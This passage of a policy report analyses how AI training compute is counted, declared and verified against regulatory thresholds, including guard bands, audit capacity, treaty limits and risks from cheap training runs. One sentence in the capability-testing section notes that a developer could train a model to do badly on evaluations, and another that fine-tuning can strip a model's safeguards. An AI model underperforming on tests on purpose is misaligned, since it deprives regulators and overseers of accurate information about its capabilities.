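| Reinforcement learning, including generated answers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14.5 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

The developer declares 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP under the narrower rule, which is below the EU threshold, but 1.06 × 10^25 under the broader rule, which means it must notify the Commission. An auditor who saw only the chip records would find 1.45 × 10^25.

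Synthetic data accounts for the whole difference between the two declarations. If the developer kept one-fifth of the samples and the Commission counted only those, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends only on the rule for rejected samples. The developer could also bring the total back to 8.1 × 10^24 by publishing the dataset.

Agreeing on one rule would still leave some uncertainty, because the Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A declaration of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be within that margin even if the true total were 1.06 × 10^25.

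Erben and colleagues propose reducing the error by having developers average two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's size. But they specify the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex, so a regulator that adopted this method would have to choose one. For estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, which is below it.

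### What a checkable declaration should contain

The main argument for a narrow rule is that developers can follow it without logging every minor use of their chips. A broad rule is harder to avoid by moving work between stages of development. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will encourage developers to design training methods around it and could discourage useful research into methods that use a lot of compute. The choice of rule matters less if a regulator requires developers to itemise their compute, because the regulator can then recalculate the total under a different rule.

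The Commission currently asks for less than this. A notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Providers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines do not specifically ask for a breakdown by activity, so the developer in the example could report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without showing how much of it was used to generate synthetic data.

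Erben and colleagues add a list of technical records that providers should keep. Combined with the disputes above, it suggests that a declaration should contain:

- the total, and the counting rule and version that the developer used
- a line for each activity, with its FLOP, whether the developer included it, and why
- the estimation method and likely error for each line, with both hardware and model-size estimates for the largest ones
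- the type and number of chips, the training time and the utilisation for each phase, along with the model's parameter count and the amount of training data
- every base model, teacher, merged model and saved copy that contributed to the final model, with a source for any compute figure that came from another company

A declaration should list excluded work separately because an auditor will find it in the chip records. In the example, the auditor has to account for 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP that the developer performed but did not have to count under the Commission's rule. If the declaration has separate entries for the repeated operations, the abandoned branch and the tests, the auditor can look for evidence of each. Without those entries, the developer can choose its explanation after the auditor finds the gap.

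In the entry for synthetic data, a developer might report that its total includes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a likely error of 15%, for generating private text, and that it kept one-fifth of that text. It would also name the model that generated the text and give the location of the generation logs. An auditor could then check the number of samples against the logs and quickly calculate the total without the compute used for rejected samples.

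Developers shouldn't have to itemise everything. Erben and colleagues would let them skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. That is too generous near a threshold, because a developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 19% and list only 9.7 × 10^24, which is below a threshold of 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which would be a better limit for unlisted work. The developer should still estimate the size of that work and add it to the total.

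The version of the rule matters because definitions can change while a model is in development. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records several changes over a few months. For example, the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model rose from 10^22 FLOP in the draft to 10^23 in the final version. For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Its count for the higher threshold is broader, so one model can correctly have two training compute figures.

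Developers will probably object to publishing this much detail, because it would show competitors how each developer divides its compute among pre-training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues surveyed the new reasoning models in 2025 and found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or compute allocation. A regulator could keep the breakdown confidential and publish only the total and the counting rule.

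## Setting the size above which a declaration must be checked

Once a regulator has settled how developers must count their compute, it can choose a verification threshold in four steps:

1. Decide what the checks are meant to catch.
2. Count the training runs above each level under consideration.
3. Compare those counts with the number of audits it can carry out in a year.
4. Add a guard band, the range just below the obligation threshold in which measurement error could hide a crossing.

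The last two steps often conflict, because a guard band lowers the threshold, which adds audits, while a shortage of auditors is a reason to raise it.

### What the checks are meant to catch

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing thresholds that match the purpose of the policy. The advice concerns which companies a law should cover, but it applies equally to deciding which declarations must be checked.

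If the purpose is to find developers who owe safety duties and don't admit it, the regulator has to check declarations just below the obligation threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were exempt or in breach.

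A compute threshold is a poor tool for catching misleading claims about cheap training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a verification threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would leave DeepSeek's cost claims unchecked.

### Counting runs and audits

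Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP (the count probably dates from mid-2025). xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from past trends, it projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Forecasts for the lower level vary more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The bottom of that range looks too low, because Epoch AI's projection implies roughly 100 models above 10^26 by the same date if growth is steady. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

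A regulator shouldn't rely on such figures for long. Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark results when developers publish no details, and it can't count models it doesn't know about. It also warns that its projections are more likely to undercount models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because developers document smaller models less often. Declarations would give a better count if the reporting threshold were well below any verification threshold under consideration. The EU's notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too high for this.

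The regulator should compare the number of checks it can do each year with the number of new models each year. If it has 12 inspectors who each work 40 weeks a year, and a full check takes 16 person-weeks, it can do 30 checks a year. Epoch AI's projection implies an average of about 16 new models a year above 10^26 between early 2025 and the start of 2027, which this team could manage. Over the following three years the average would be more than 55 a year, and the team could check only about half of the new models.

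### The guard band

If the obligation threshold is T and an honest estimate can be too low by a factor of up to k, a developer whose model has just crossed T could honestly declare as little as T/k. To be sure of examining every such case, the regulator has to check all declarations of T/k or more. If T is 10^25 FLOP and k is 2, checks start at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they would start at 5 × 10^25 FLOP if those states required developers to declare a figure.

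The right k depends on the estimation method, which a later section examines. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from two methods differ by at most a factor of 2, so k should be 2 if a developer may declare the lower estimate while the regulator relies on the higher one. If the true value were always the geometric mean of the two estimates, each would be off by a factor of at most about 1.4, and checks could start at 7.1 × 10^24. With the Commission's 30% tolerance, checks could start at 7.7 × 10^24, but only for developers whose estimates stay within it.

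A larger k means more work. The table below combines Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 with an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. It is based on the assumption that the count rises at a steady proportional rate as the threshold falls from 10^25 to 10^24.

| Largest honest error (k) | Checks start at (FLOP) | Models to check | Of these, in the guard band |
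|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 10^25 | 33 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 35–37 | 2–4 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 37–46 | 4–13 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 40–56 | 7–23 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^24 | 44–72 | 11–39 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 50–100 | 17–67 |

These are totals since the first such model, so the number in any one year would be smaller. The counts in the lower rows are probably too low, for the reason Epoch AI gives. Even so, a guard band for a factor of 2 looks affordable, since it adds 13% to 40% to the number of checks. A guard band for a factor of 10 could triple the number. Better measurement standards may therefore save more money on audits than they cost.

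An unclear counting rule, like poor measurement, lowers the size at which checks must start. In the example in the previous section, the chips performed 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.8 times the 8.1 × 10^24 that the developer declared under the narrower rule. If a regulator left the rule open and estimates could also be off by a factor of 2, the combined factor would be about 3.6 and checks would have to start at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

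A developer that declares more than T has already accepted the duties, so understating the amount usually has no legal effect. A regulator with too few inspectors could check those declarations briefly and reserve full checks for declarations in the guard band. However, if the law sets a second, higher threshold, that threshold needs its own guard band.

The band also makes cheating harder. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could escape all duties by declaring 9.9 × 10^24 if nobody checked below T. If checks began at 5 × 10^24, it would have to understate its compute by more than a factor of 3 to avoid one, and its chip records, electricity use and model size would all have to fit the false figure. Some developers might still try, so the regulator also needs random checks below 5 × 10^24.

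### Fixed levels, moving levels and the top N models

The level T/k stays fixed as long as the law and the measurement standard do not change. Developers can plan around it, but the checking workload grows as more of them exceed it. A regulator could avoid this growth by tying the level to the largest known run or by checking only the N largest models.

Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so under the one-tenth rule described earlier, a record-setting run would fall below the threshold for checks after 17 to 20 months. This suits a regulator that wants to study only the newest models, but it is much less suitable for enforcing a fixed legal duty: if the largest run were 10^27 FLOP, checks would start at 10^26, and nobody would examine declarations around the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

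A moving threshold also makes planning harder, because a developer can't be sure what it will be when training ends. And since the threshold depends on one company's declaration, the regulator would have to verify that declaration before applying the rule to anyone else. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend in frontier training compute instead, so that a single false or unusual figure would matter less.

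Checking the top N models keeps the workload constant. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But if a regulator had checked only the 15 largest of Epoch AI's 33 models, it would have skipped the other 18, including all those nearest 10^25, where a small error matters most. A developer could also avoid an audit by under-declaring just enough to rank sixteenth. The regulator would struggle to notice this, because it would be ranking models by unchecked figures.

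A top-N rule could still leave a regulator with a growing workload, depending on how it ranks models. Epoch AI, for example, classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. In a period of fast growth, most large new models would meet that definition.

The fixed level T/k is the best of these options for protecting a fixed obligation threshold. A ranking is more useful for deciding which models above that level deserve a closer look.

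### Whether to raise the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's obligation threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If the EU did so and k remained 2, the verification threshold would rise from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

They argue that the present threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the authorities should concentrate on only as many models as they can evaluate properly. They propose reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and whether developers now need less compute to reach the same capability. Each review would have to allow for future growth in compute, because frontier compute roughly doubles every six months and a threshold that covers the right number of models in January will cover too many by July.

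Frequent changes to the threshold could affect developers partway through a training run that takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish projected ranges for future thresholds and to avoid sudden changes except in an emergency. They also lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond faster than a scheduled review but would leave developers less certain about future thresholds.

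The weakest part of Erben and colleagues' argument is that they give no figure for regulatory capacity. Their recommendation depends on how many models the authorities can realistically evaluate, but they leave that as an open question. The new threshold also might not stay selective for long. If Epoch AI's projection is right, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, already more than the 10 to 20 they have in mind.

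Improvements in algorithms are also a reason not to raise the threshold at all. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after about two and a half years. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold would have to be lower if algorithms improved fast enough. They believe compute is still growing faster than efficiency, but say the measurements are very uncertain.

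Later improvements to a finished model are another reason for caution. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that they can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A 5-fold gain could bring a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP up to the standard of one trained with 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. The article suggests a "safety buffer", with oversight starting below the level that causes concern. This buffer would be wider than a guard band for measurement error. If the level of concern were 10^25, oversight would start at 2 × 10^24 to allow for a 5-fold improvement, or at about 3 × 10^23 to allow for a 30-fold one.

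The same article nevertheless opposes setting thresholds far below the frontier, because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks and covering them would burden both regulators and developers. That judgement dates from a time when no known model had passed 10^26.

The EU could raise the obligation threshold without raising the verification threshold as far. Checking a compute figure should take much less work than evaluating a model's capabilities, so limited capacity is a weaker reason to restrict checks than to restrict evaluations. Reliable figures for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would also help the Commission decide which of them to designate individually.

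### Why treaty proposals use such different numbers

Proposals for international AI agreements use thresholds to decide which training to license or forbid. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that four specify threshold levels: those by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. All figures below are in FLOP.

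| Proposal | Licence or monitoring required above | Training forbidden above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 for new models; 10^23 for further training of existing ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No level given | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 |

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe one success anywhere could be irreversible, so their November 2025 draft agreement forbids training well below the size at which they expect danger. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. They set it this low partly because better algorithms will make models trained at that size more capable over time. The separate limit on further training covers every model created before the agreement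 takes effect. Developers have released many of those models openly, so governments couldn't stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

Miotti et al. and Aguirre would license training runs up to a thousand times that size. Their licensing threshold of 10^25 matches the EU's obligation threshold, which makes sense if the purpose is to select large models for scrutiny.

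The gap between the two levels in the draft by Scher and colleagues is also much wider than a guard band. Monitoring starts at a hundredth of the forbidden size, and measurement errors are far smaller than a factor of 100. The gap reflects a lack of trust between the parties, and the monitoring would also let the supervising body track how quickly algorithms were improving. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a government would have to hand over the training code, the data and a compute estimate, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 because hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident. A run of that size takes 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week at their peak rate, and those chips cost around $500,000 in total in 2025.

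A low limit is harder to enforce because a small cluster is easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features on the outside. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s would take nearly ten months to perform 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 would take the same time to perform 10^26. Someone willing to wait that long could therefore break a 10^24 limit with a cluster in a container, but to reach 10^26 they would need a data centre that satellites can usually spot. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and that a state trying to hide a data centre might conceal a larger one.

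Scher and colleagues address this by also restricting hardware. They would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, and a cluster of exactly that size would need two years at its peak rate to perform 10^24 FLOP. A national regulator that only wants accurate declarations has no comparable control over chips and would gain little from copying such a low monitoring threshold.

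### Comparison with greenhouse-gas reporting

Many laws use size to decide who faces closer scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Greenhouse-gas reporting is a closer parallel because the amount of independent checking depends on size.

Under the rules in force in 2024, California generally required industrial facilities to report their emissions if they emitted at least 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and to have an accredited outside verifier check the reports if they emitted at least 25,000 tonnes. The EU's emissions trading system required verification at every installation it covered but set a stricter standard for the largest. Verifiers treated errors as material if they exceeded 5% of reported emissions at installations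 emitting up to 500,000 tonnes a year, or 2% at larger ones. A 5% error at a plant emitting 400,000 tonnes and a 2% error at a plant emitting a million tonnes both amount to 20,000 tonnes.

Compute rules could copy California's arrangement, with a low threshold for reporting and a somewhat higher one for compulsory verification. The EU's error tolerance would work badly for compute. A company in the EU's emissions trading system has to surrender an allowance for every tonne it emits, so a given percentage error is worth more money at a larger plant. AI developers, however, take on duties all at once when they cross a threshold. In the EU, an estimate that is 30% too low can exempt a developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it makes no legal difference to one whose model took 10^27. The tolerance for compute should therefore be strictest near the threshold at which duties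 begin, whatever the size of the largest runs.

Emissions are also easier to verify than training compute. A plant usually stays in one place and operates for years, so a verifier can compare its figures with earlier ones and with its fuel purchases. A training run happens once, and the developer may have split it between several data centres. If compute estimates were reliable to within 5%, the guard band below 10^25 could start at 9.5 × 10^24 instead of 5 × 10^24.

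The biggest difference is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever plant emits it, whereas two developers can each use 10^25 FLOP to train models that pose very different risks.

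## Cheap training runs that may still be dangerous

A training run far below any size threshold can carry high risk. Checking its declared compute may not reveal the danger, because the figure may be accurate. Developers can get a capable model from a small run in four main ways. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a capability requires. A developer can add a little training to a strong existing model. Some specialised models never need much compute. And a modest model can perform better if it computes for longer each time someone uses it.

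### Algorithms that need less compute each year

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today. If the compute needed to reach it falls threefold each year, a developer will need 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, or only 4.6 × 10^23 if it falls sixfold each year. Both runs would go unchecked even if the EU had a guard band starting at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The table below starts from Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for the computing in a 10^26 FLOP run.

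| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Cost at unchanged prices | Cost if the 49% trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | $8.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million | $780,000 |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 | $98,000 |
| 10× | 10^23 | $70,000 | $21,000 |

The last column may be too low for a developer that rents its chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents as demand surged. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for a group of chips that includes the H100 at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, up from $1.35 in October 2024, although the listings behind the median change from month to month. But chip prices matter less than algorithms. With a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and the 49% trend for chips, the cost falls 89-fold in three years, with a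 factor of 27 from algorithms and 3.3 from cheaper chips.

The yearly gain in training efficiency is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year.

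Estimates from newer models are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with the least compute at the time. The median line gives a yearly gain of 16×, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement gives about 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares similarly capable models directly and finds yearly gains of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

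With so few models to compare, one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Projected over a year, that is a more than 200-million-fold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses this comparison and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. After three years at 2×, the run in the example would still exceed the EU's threshold. After three years at 50×, it would need only 8 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $560 at unchanged prices, which is a reason to doubt that such a rate could last that long.

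The higher rates may also not apply to small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments in which Transformers, the design behind today's language models, had a greater advantage over the older LSTM design in larger runs. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have made training only 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would have brought over the same period. According to Epoch AI, extending the results to 10^23 FLOP suggests a gain of about 2.2× a year. But the largest experiment used only about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers did not test better data or post-training, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the recent progress.

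*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if algorithms mainly help large runs, capability at a fixed amount of compute will eventually stop improving. It adds that a lasting shortage of compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that suit small runs. A yearly gain of 3× to 10× seems a reasonable assumption for a regulator planning three years ahead.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

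### A little training on a strong model

Anyone who starts from a strong model can skip the expensive pre-training stage. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $700,000, and 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $70,000.

That small share can improve a model substantially. According to one estimate collected by Epoch AI, the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Further training can also make a model less safe without making it more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the platform that hosts it can remain in place.

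Heim and Koessler doubt that post-training can make a model more capable than others that had orders of magnitude more pre-training, partly because some post-training methods work better on larger models. If they are right, the danger from cheap training runs depends mostly on which base models people can get. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune it for a customer. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, making it "open-weight", anyone can train the model further and the company can't take it back.

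The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models therefore determines how soon this kind of misuse becomes possible. This lag can be short. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months while using less training compute, perhaps with help from distillation.

One case doesn't establish an average, but the efficiency estimates allow a rough calculation. An open-weight developer that can afford a fifth of the compute used to train the leading closed model will need about 18 months to match it if training efficiency improves threefold a year, 8 months if it improves tenfold and less than 5 months if it improves sixtyfold. Regulators have about that long to act on what they learn from testing the closed model.

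Distillation is another way to build on a strong model. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The saving is so large because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which the counting rules for distillation also exclude.

The law is poorly suited to small additions of training compute. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies an existing model using 1% of the original training compute does not become the provider of the modified model. A regulator could have a verified compute figure for the base model and know nothing about the versions other people have made from it.

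### Specialised models

Heim and Koessler report that AI tools built for a particular biological task, such as predicting protein structure, generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, had already used six times this much compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, its training would cost about $420,000, which many universities and small companies could afford.

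However, Hooker found no sign that the models above or near 10^23 operations were clearly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler explain that researchers have not established firm scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and that data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models. Training compute is therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous a biological tool is, whether the compute is high or low.

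*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that the model predicted to be at least as deadly. Somebody would still have to make and test a substance before it could be used as a weapon, but the tool would have fallen below any plausible compute threshold.

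### More computing at the time of use

Inference is the computing a model does when someone uses it. A developer or user can improve the results by having the model reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. They can also build the model into an agent, which gives it tools and memory and lets it work through many steps. None of this adds to training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK regimes attach no duties to inference.

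*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute by a factor of 10 if they use 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If this tradeoff also works in reverse, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP by using 3 to 10 times as much compute per task.

The user then pays more for each task. Suppose a task costs $1 on the larger model and $10 on the smaller one. The smaller model saves $63 million in training, so it is cheaper overall for up to 7 million tasks. A company serving the public would soon exceed that number, but someone who wanted a few hundred difficult answers would not. Serious misuse may require only a small number of answers.

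### Hooker's objection and the replies

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She points out that under these thresholds, two models trained with the same number of FLOP are treated as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. She also objects that lawmakers never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number.

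Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that beat larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure size in parameters rather than compute. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a smaller model can take more compute to train. Hooker's case is stronger on better data and inference, which can improve a model without adding to its training FLOP.

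Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes compute thresholds as adequate for getting a few large developers to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for rules that impose costs on developers.

Defenders of thresholds reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that continues, regulators will see a dangerous capability in a large run before smaller runs can reproduce it. Better algorithms would then reduce the compute needed for that capability. A fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would take about 25 months if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a year if it rose tenfold, and less than seven months if it rose sixtyfold. The largest models will probably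 also be the first to show what heavy use of inference can do.

This is a good reply to the worry about algorithms, as long as regulators use the time. It is less reassuring about post-training, because a developer may have published a model's parameters before a test reveals what the model can do with further training. Regulators also can't use the largest language models to anticipate the dangers of a specialised biological model that works in a different way.

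Another reply, from Heim and Koessler, is that a threshold is only a first filter. Closer tests can then clear harmless models above the threshold, but this doesn't help with a dangerous model below it, which nobody will test. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave those partly to other laws. They also point out that better algorithms don't always require a lower threshold, because society may learn to defend itself against a capability as it spreads.

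The European Commission's power to designate smaller models fills part of this gap. In principle, it could cover a model whose capabilities come from better algorithms, post-training or heavy inference. But the Commission first has to know about the model, and a small developer may have no reason to notify anyone. The power also applies only to general-purpose models, so it probably excludes a narrow protein model. Specialised models are the only group that none of the three replies does much to address.

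### Triggers that do not depend on size

One proposal would keep a compute threshold but adjust it for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute". But it is hard to agree on how much to adjust the threshold. After three years, it would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and 10^22 FLOP if they became ten times as efficient. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Hooker would combine several measures in a risk index and set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, but a regulator can't calculate a percentile without data on the small models too.

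A capability test comes closer to measuring the danger itself, and could catch a dangerous general-purpose model however its developer made it. But it can be run only once a model exists, and showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there is no standard testing method, and that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on the tests.

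Checkers would have to confirm that the tested model is the one people will use, test it with further training and ample inference compute, and repeat the tests as training and inference methods improve. If a full test took as long as one of the compute checks in the previous section, checkers could verify one fewer FLOP figure for each test they ran. A short automated test could help them choose which small models to test fully.

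Subject-specific thresholds are the most direct response to specialised models. They require the checker to verify a second figure, the share of training data on that subject. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that this may be technically difficult, especially for models trained on mixed data. The regulator would have to specify whether it measures the biological share by tokens, file size or the compute spent on each kind of data, because the three can give different results. It would also face many more declarations. With a guard band for a factor of 2, checks for a 10^23 FLOP threshold would start at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $35,000 of computing.

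For post-training, a rule that covers any model derived from a covered model works better than a compute threshold. The new developer would take on duties that apply to the original model, however little compute they added. The inspector's main job would be to establish which model the new one came from. This is fairly easy for a fine-tuned copy, because most of its parameters stay close to the original's and an inspector with both models can compare them. A distilled model has its own parameters, so the inspector would need records of where its training data came from.

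A popular open-weight model may have thousands of modified versions, most of them harmless. A regulator could ask all their developers to name the parent model but examine only those who changed its capabilities or removed its safeguards. Someone who intends to misuse a model won't declare it, so the rule would work mainly on companies that want to operate openly.

A company-based threshold would cover every model from a developer above a certain revenue or research budget. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on AI research and trains 20 models with 10^24 FLOP each. No model reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a company-based rule would cover all 20. The revenue test in the American state laws applies only to companies that already have a frontier model.

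Under company-based rules, the checker would start with the company's financial accounts, which an outside auditor has often already examined. It would have to include affiliates so that the company's structure did not affect the result. It would then need a complete list of the company's models, including small ones, but would no longer have to check whether each had crossed a FLOP threshold. This makes company-based rules attractive for large developers, whatever mix of algorithms, post-training and inference they use. The rules would miss a start-up with little revenue or a university biology laboratory, so a regulator would still need capability tests or subject-specific rules for those, and perhaps random audits of small runs.

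## Spreading limited audits over many declarations

A regulator that can audit only some declarations has to decide whether to cover as many as possible or concentrate on those where a false figure would do the most damage. Audit coverage is the share of declarations, or of declared compute, that an independent auditor checks. The value at stake in a declaration is how much a false figure could harm other people, financially or otherwise, or benefit the developer.

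A hypothetical country receives 30 declarations a year: three for runs of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, seven for runs of 3 × 10^25 and 20 for runs of 2 × 10^24. If the regulator audits the three largest runs, it covers 10% of the runs and 71% of the compute. If it audits the ten largest, it covers 33% of the runs and 95% of the compute. Auditing the 20 small runs as well would triple the number of audits and add less than 5% of the compute.

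The case for stopping at ten is weaker than these percentages suggest, because they weight each run by the figure its developer declared. A developer that understates a run therefore also makes it look less important. If one of the 20 small runs really took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it accounts for about 3% of all the compute, yet the regulator counts it as 0.2%.

The ten largest developers also have less to gain from lying, because under a law like the EU's they have already accepted the heavier duties. Any developer that escaped those duties by understating its compute is among the other 20.

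### Ranking by possible harm

Small runs can also be dangerous, so suppose specialists score each model in the example for possible harm. They give 10 points to each of the three largest models, 4 points to each of the seven medium ones and 1 point to each of 17 small ones. The other three small models get 20 points each, because two can design biological molecules and one is an open-weight model whose developer has removed its safeguards.

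The scores total 135 points. The ten largest runs account for 95% of the compute but only 43% of the points. If the regulator instead audits the ten models with the highest scores, it covers the three dangerous small models, the three largest models and four of the medium ones, which together account for 79% of the points and 85% of the compute.

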